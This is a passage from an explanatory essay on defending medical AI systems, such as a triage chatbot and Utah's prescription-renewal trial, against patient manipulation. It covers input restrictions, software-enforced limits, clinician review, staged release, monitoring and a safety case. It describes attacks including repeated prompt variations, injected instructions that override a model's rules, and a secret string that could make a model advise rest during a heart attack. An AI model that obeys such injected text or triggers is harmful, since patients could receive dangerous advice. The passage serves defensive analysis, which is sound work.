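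Stanovsky and colleagues reply that punishment can deter a doctor but cannot reform an AI system. Doctors are also harder to attack repeatedly. Patients lie to them, for instance to obtain opioids, but each attempt takes an appointment, and the doctor may remember the last one. If a lie works 1% of the time, a patient who tries it on five doctors has about a 5% chance of success. A patient who sends 500 independent variations to a chatbot has about a 99% chance, and can share the successful one with everyone who uses the same model.

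### Restricting what goes in

A manufacturer can remove some attacks from the threat model by controlling who supplies inputs and in what form. The insurer could accept only photographs that a clinic's camera has digitally signed at the moment of capture. The dermatologist could then not alter the pixels without invalidating the signature. The triage chatbot could ask fixed questions, ignore outside documents, and allow each verified patient only a few attempts a day. These limits would block hidden instructions in records and most role-play.

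Utah provides a partial example. In January 2026, the state began a trial in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, patients must verify that they are in the state, and the system reviews their prescription history and asks clinical questions. So if the history is accurate, a patient can't obtain a drug just by claiming to have taken it before.

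Restrictions still leave room for deception. The dermatologist can draw on the skin before taking the photograph, or photograph somebody else's melanoma. A patient with chest pain can tick "no" when asked about it. Becker's mentions the concern that people with substance use disorders could manipulate automated systems to get drugs. Tight restrictions also prevent patients from reporting symptoms that are not on the list.

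### Limiting what the system can do alone

Limiting what a system is permitted to do reduces what an attacker can gain, even if the attack on the model succeeds. Doctronic's system can only renew prescriptions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that 192 drugs are permitted, and Becker's reports that pain drugs, ADHD drugs and injections are excluded. These exclusions cover many of the drugs that people have the strongest motives to obtain. Loosening the limits would weaken this protection, and Fortune (2026) reports that the founders hope to add some new prescriptions, such as antibiotics, if the system proves safe.

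The triage chatbot could be allowed to send patients to urgent care on its own but need a nurse's approval before telling them to stay at home. A patient seeking false reassurance would then have to convince the nurse too. However, a patient who wants a same-day appointment could still exaggerate their symptoms, and a third party could flood an emergency department with false alarms.

Ordinary software outside the model has to enforce these limits. An instruction such as "never tell a patient to stay at home" is only more text for the model to read, and a prompt injection may override it. The software must also block the chatbot's whole reply, not just the formal recommendation, because a sentence such as "this sounds like simple anxiety" could still persuade the patient to stay at home.

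### Clinician review

A clinician who checks every output can stop attacks that produce visibly wrong answers. If someone invisibly alters a photograph of a harmless mole, a dermatologist employed by the insurer should still see a harmless mole. US states also tend to expect a licensed person to remain accountable when AI helps provide care, according to Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026).

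But clinicians often defer to wrong advice from a computer, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The AI product was simulated and its errors were unusually frequent, so these figures may not apply to a real clinic.

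*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a similar result from a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, who were less accurate than normal when the AI was wrong. It adds that people defer more to advice that is harder to check, and that showing them the AI's reasons does not reliably help.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, provides some more encouraging evidence. A classification program could barely tell the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that the doctors were not simply copying its output. But the analysis compared the notes as a whole, so it doesn't show how often a doctor would catch a wrong suggestion.

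If nurses caught 45.5% of the triage chatbot's dangerous answers, the upper bound from 1,000 clean prompts would fall only from 0.30% to 0.16%. A hospital could measure the real catch rate by planting wrong answers among those that nurses review. It could also ask nurses to record their own judgement before they see the chatbot's. Neither step helps when a patient has hidden a symptom, because the nurse reads the same misleading message.

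### Staged release

Releasing a system in stages limits how many patients an undiscovered weakness can harm, though it doesn't rule out any attacks. In Utah, doctors review the first 250 prescription renewals in each category of drugs before the system may act alone there, and Fortune reports that a 10% sample is reviewed after that. The UK commission has recommended a similar "L plate" stage, in which clinicians would try out new AI models under close supervision, according to Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up*.

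Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, so they disagreed with a renewal in about 6.5 of every 100 cases. The sample was small and the reviewing doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Disagreement does not always mean that the system was wrong, but a supervised stage should reveal disagreements like these before the system acts alone.

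If doctors check the system's first 250 cases and find no errors, its error rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. These checks are much less likely to reveal an attack than an ordinary error. If one request in 100,000 is an attack, the chance that the first 250 include one is about 0.25%. An attacker who knows the schedule can also wait until the doctors stop checking every case.

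### Monitoring and the power to withdraw

Monitoring can stop people from reusing an attack, but only after somebody notices it. Suppose clinicians review a random share r of conversations and recognise a share s of the successful attacks they see. On average, the attack will succeed

1/(rs)

times before they recognise it. If they review 1% of conversations and recognise half the attacks, this comes to 200 successes.

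The delay depends on how often people use the attack. If a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a day and one in 100,000 is a successful attack, 200 successes take about five and a half years. A popular attack with 100 successes a day would be detected in about two days, but it would have affected as many patients by then. Each further day before the manufacturer blocks the attack or withdraws the product would add another 100. Reviewing 10% of conversations, as in Utah's later stage, cuts the average number of successes before detection to 20 at the same recognition rate. Software that looks for many similar messages could detect attacks sooner, unless attackers vary the wording.

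Complaints are a poor substitute for review. A patient who tricked the chatbot into giving the desired answer will not report it, and neither will the dermatologist. Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare* says that many British clinicians do not know that the Yellow Card scheme, the national system for reporting problems with medicines and devices, covers AI products. Rerunning the original tests, as Paragon plans to do, would show whether a product had become worse at them but would not reveal a new attack.

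Someone must also have the authority and staff to act. The UK recommendations include powers to withdraw a product's approval and to penalise its developer. In the United States, the FDA can order some manufacturers to collect data after approval, but Paragon reports that the FDA considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to expand this surveillance much.

### A safety case for the triage chatbot

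A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It breaks that broad claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that manufacturers in healthcare, nuclear power and the car industry use assurance cases, a broader category that includes safety cases, to show regulators that they meet a standard. These cases can run to several hundred pages, and people still do most of the reviewing.

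Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends testing a product's safeguards, the code that assembles its prompts, and the surrounding application separately. This helps show which part of the product each claim depends on. Citing earlier work, Zhou adds that a safety case should state its uncertainties and address them through backup systems, monitoring and safe fallback behaviour. Zhou's example is a help assistant for clinical research software, which carries much less risk than a triage chatbot.

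For the triage chatbot, the main claim might be that it is acceptably safe for advising one clinic's adult patients on how urgently to seek care, even if they try to manipulate it. The table outlines the supporting claims.

| Claim | Rests on | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gives dangerous advice on at most 0.3% of the clinic's ordinary messages | Testing | 1,000 new, independent prompts with no failures, checked by clinicians | A change in the patients, or failures that the clinicians miss |
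| A skilled red team rarely succeeds | Testing | 20 independent campaigns with no failures, plus campaigns against a copy with a planted fault | A kind of attack that no team tried |
| Text from records and websites never reaches the model | Design | Inspection of the software | A patient who pastes in text, or a later product feature |
| No patient receives advice to stay at home without a nurse's approval | Design | Code that holds every other reply to a fixed, pre-approved wording | A fault in the code, or a fixed reply that patients misread |
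| Nurses miss at most 5% of dangerous advice to stay at home | Testing | 59 planted errors, all caught | Tired nurses, or real errors that are harder to spot |
| The clinic detects and blocks new attacks quickly | Monitoring | Drills with planted attacks, and a tested way to switch off the chatbot | Attacks that leave a normal-looking conversation |
| The system in use is the one that passed the tests | Design and monitoring | A fixed model version, and new tests after every change | An unannounced change by the model's supplier |

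The nurse-approval rule must hold for every input, but it applies to ordinary software instead of the model. The code that holds back replies can be short enough for engineers to prove that it never releases one without approval, though the proof does not cover the nurse's decision. If a patient adds a secret twelve-character string to a description of a heart attack, the model may recommend rest, but the reply goes to a nurse who can read the description.

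For ordinary messages, the two error rates can be multiplied. If dangerous advice to stay at home occurs at most 0.3% of the time and nurses miss at most 5% of it, such advice reaches at most about one patient in 6,700, with at least 90% confidence. This assumes that real errors are no harder to spot than the planted ones. The nurses would be the main protection against an attacker.

The nurses' workload limits where this design is practical. If a clinic has 200 conversations a day, 30% end in advice to stay at home, and each review takes five minutes, the nurses spend five hours a day on review. At the same rates, a national service with 100,000 conversations a day would need more than 300 nurses on eight-hour shifts. The service might relax the approval rule to save money, but the main claim of the safety case would then need other support.

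None of the claims protects a patient who hides chest pain from both the chatbot and the nurse. A telephone call might reveal the symptom, but a determined patient could lie again. The manufacturer should list this as a remaining risk so the regulator can decide whether to accept it.
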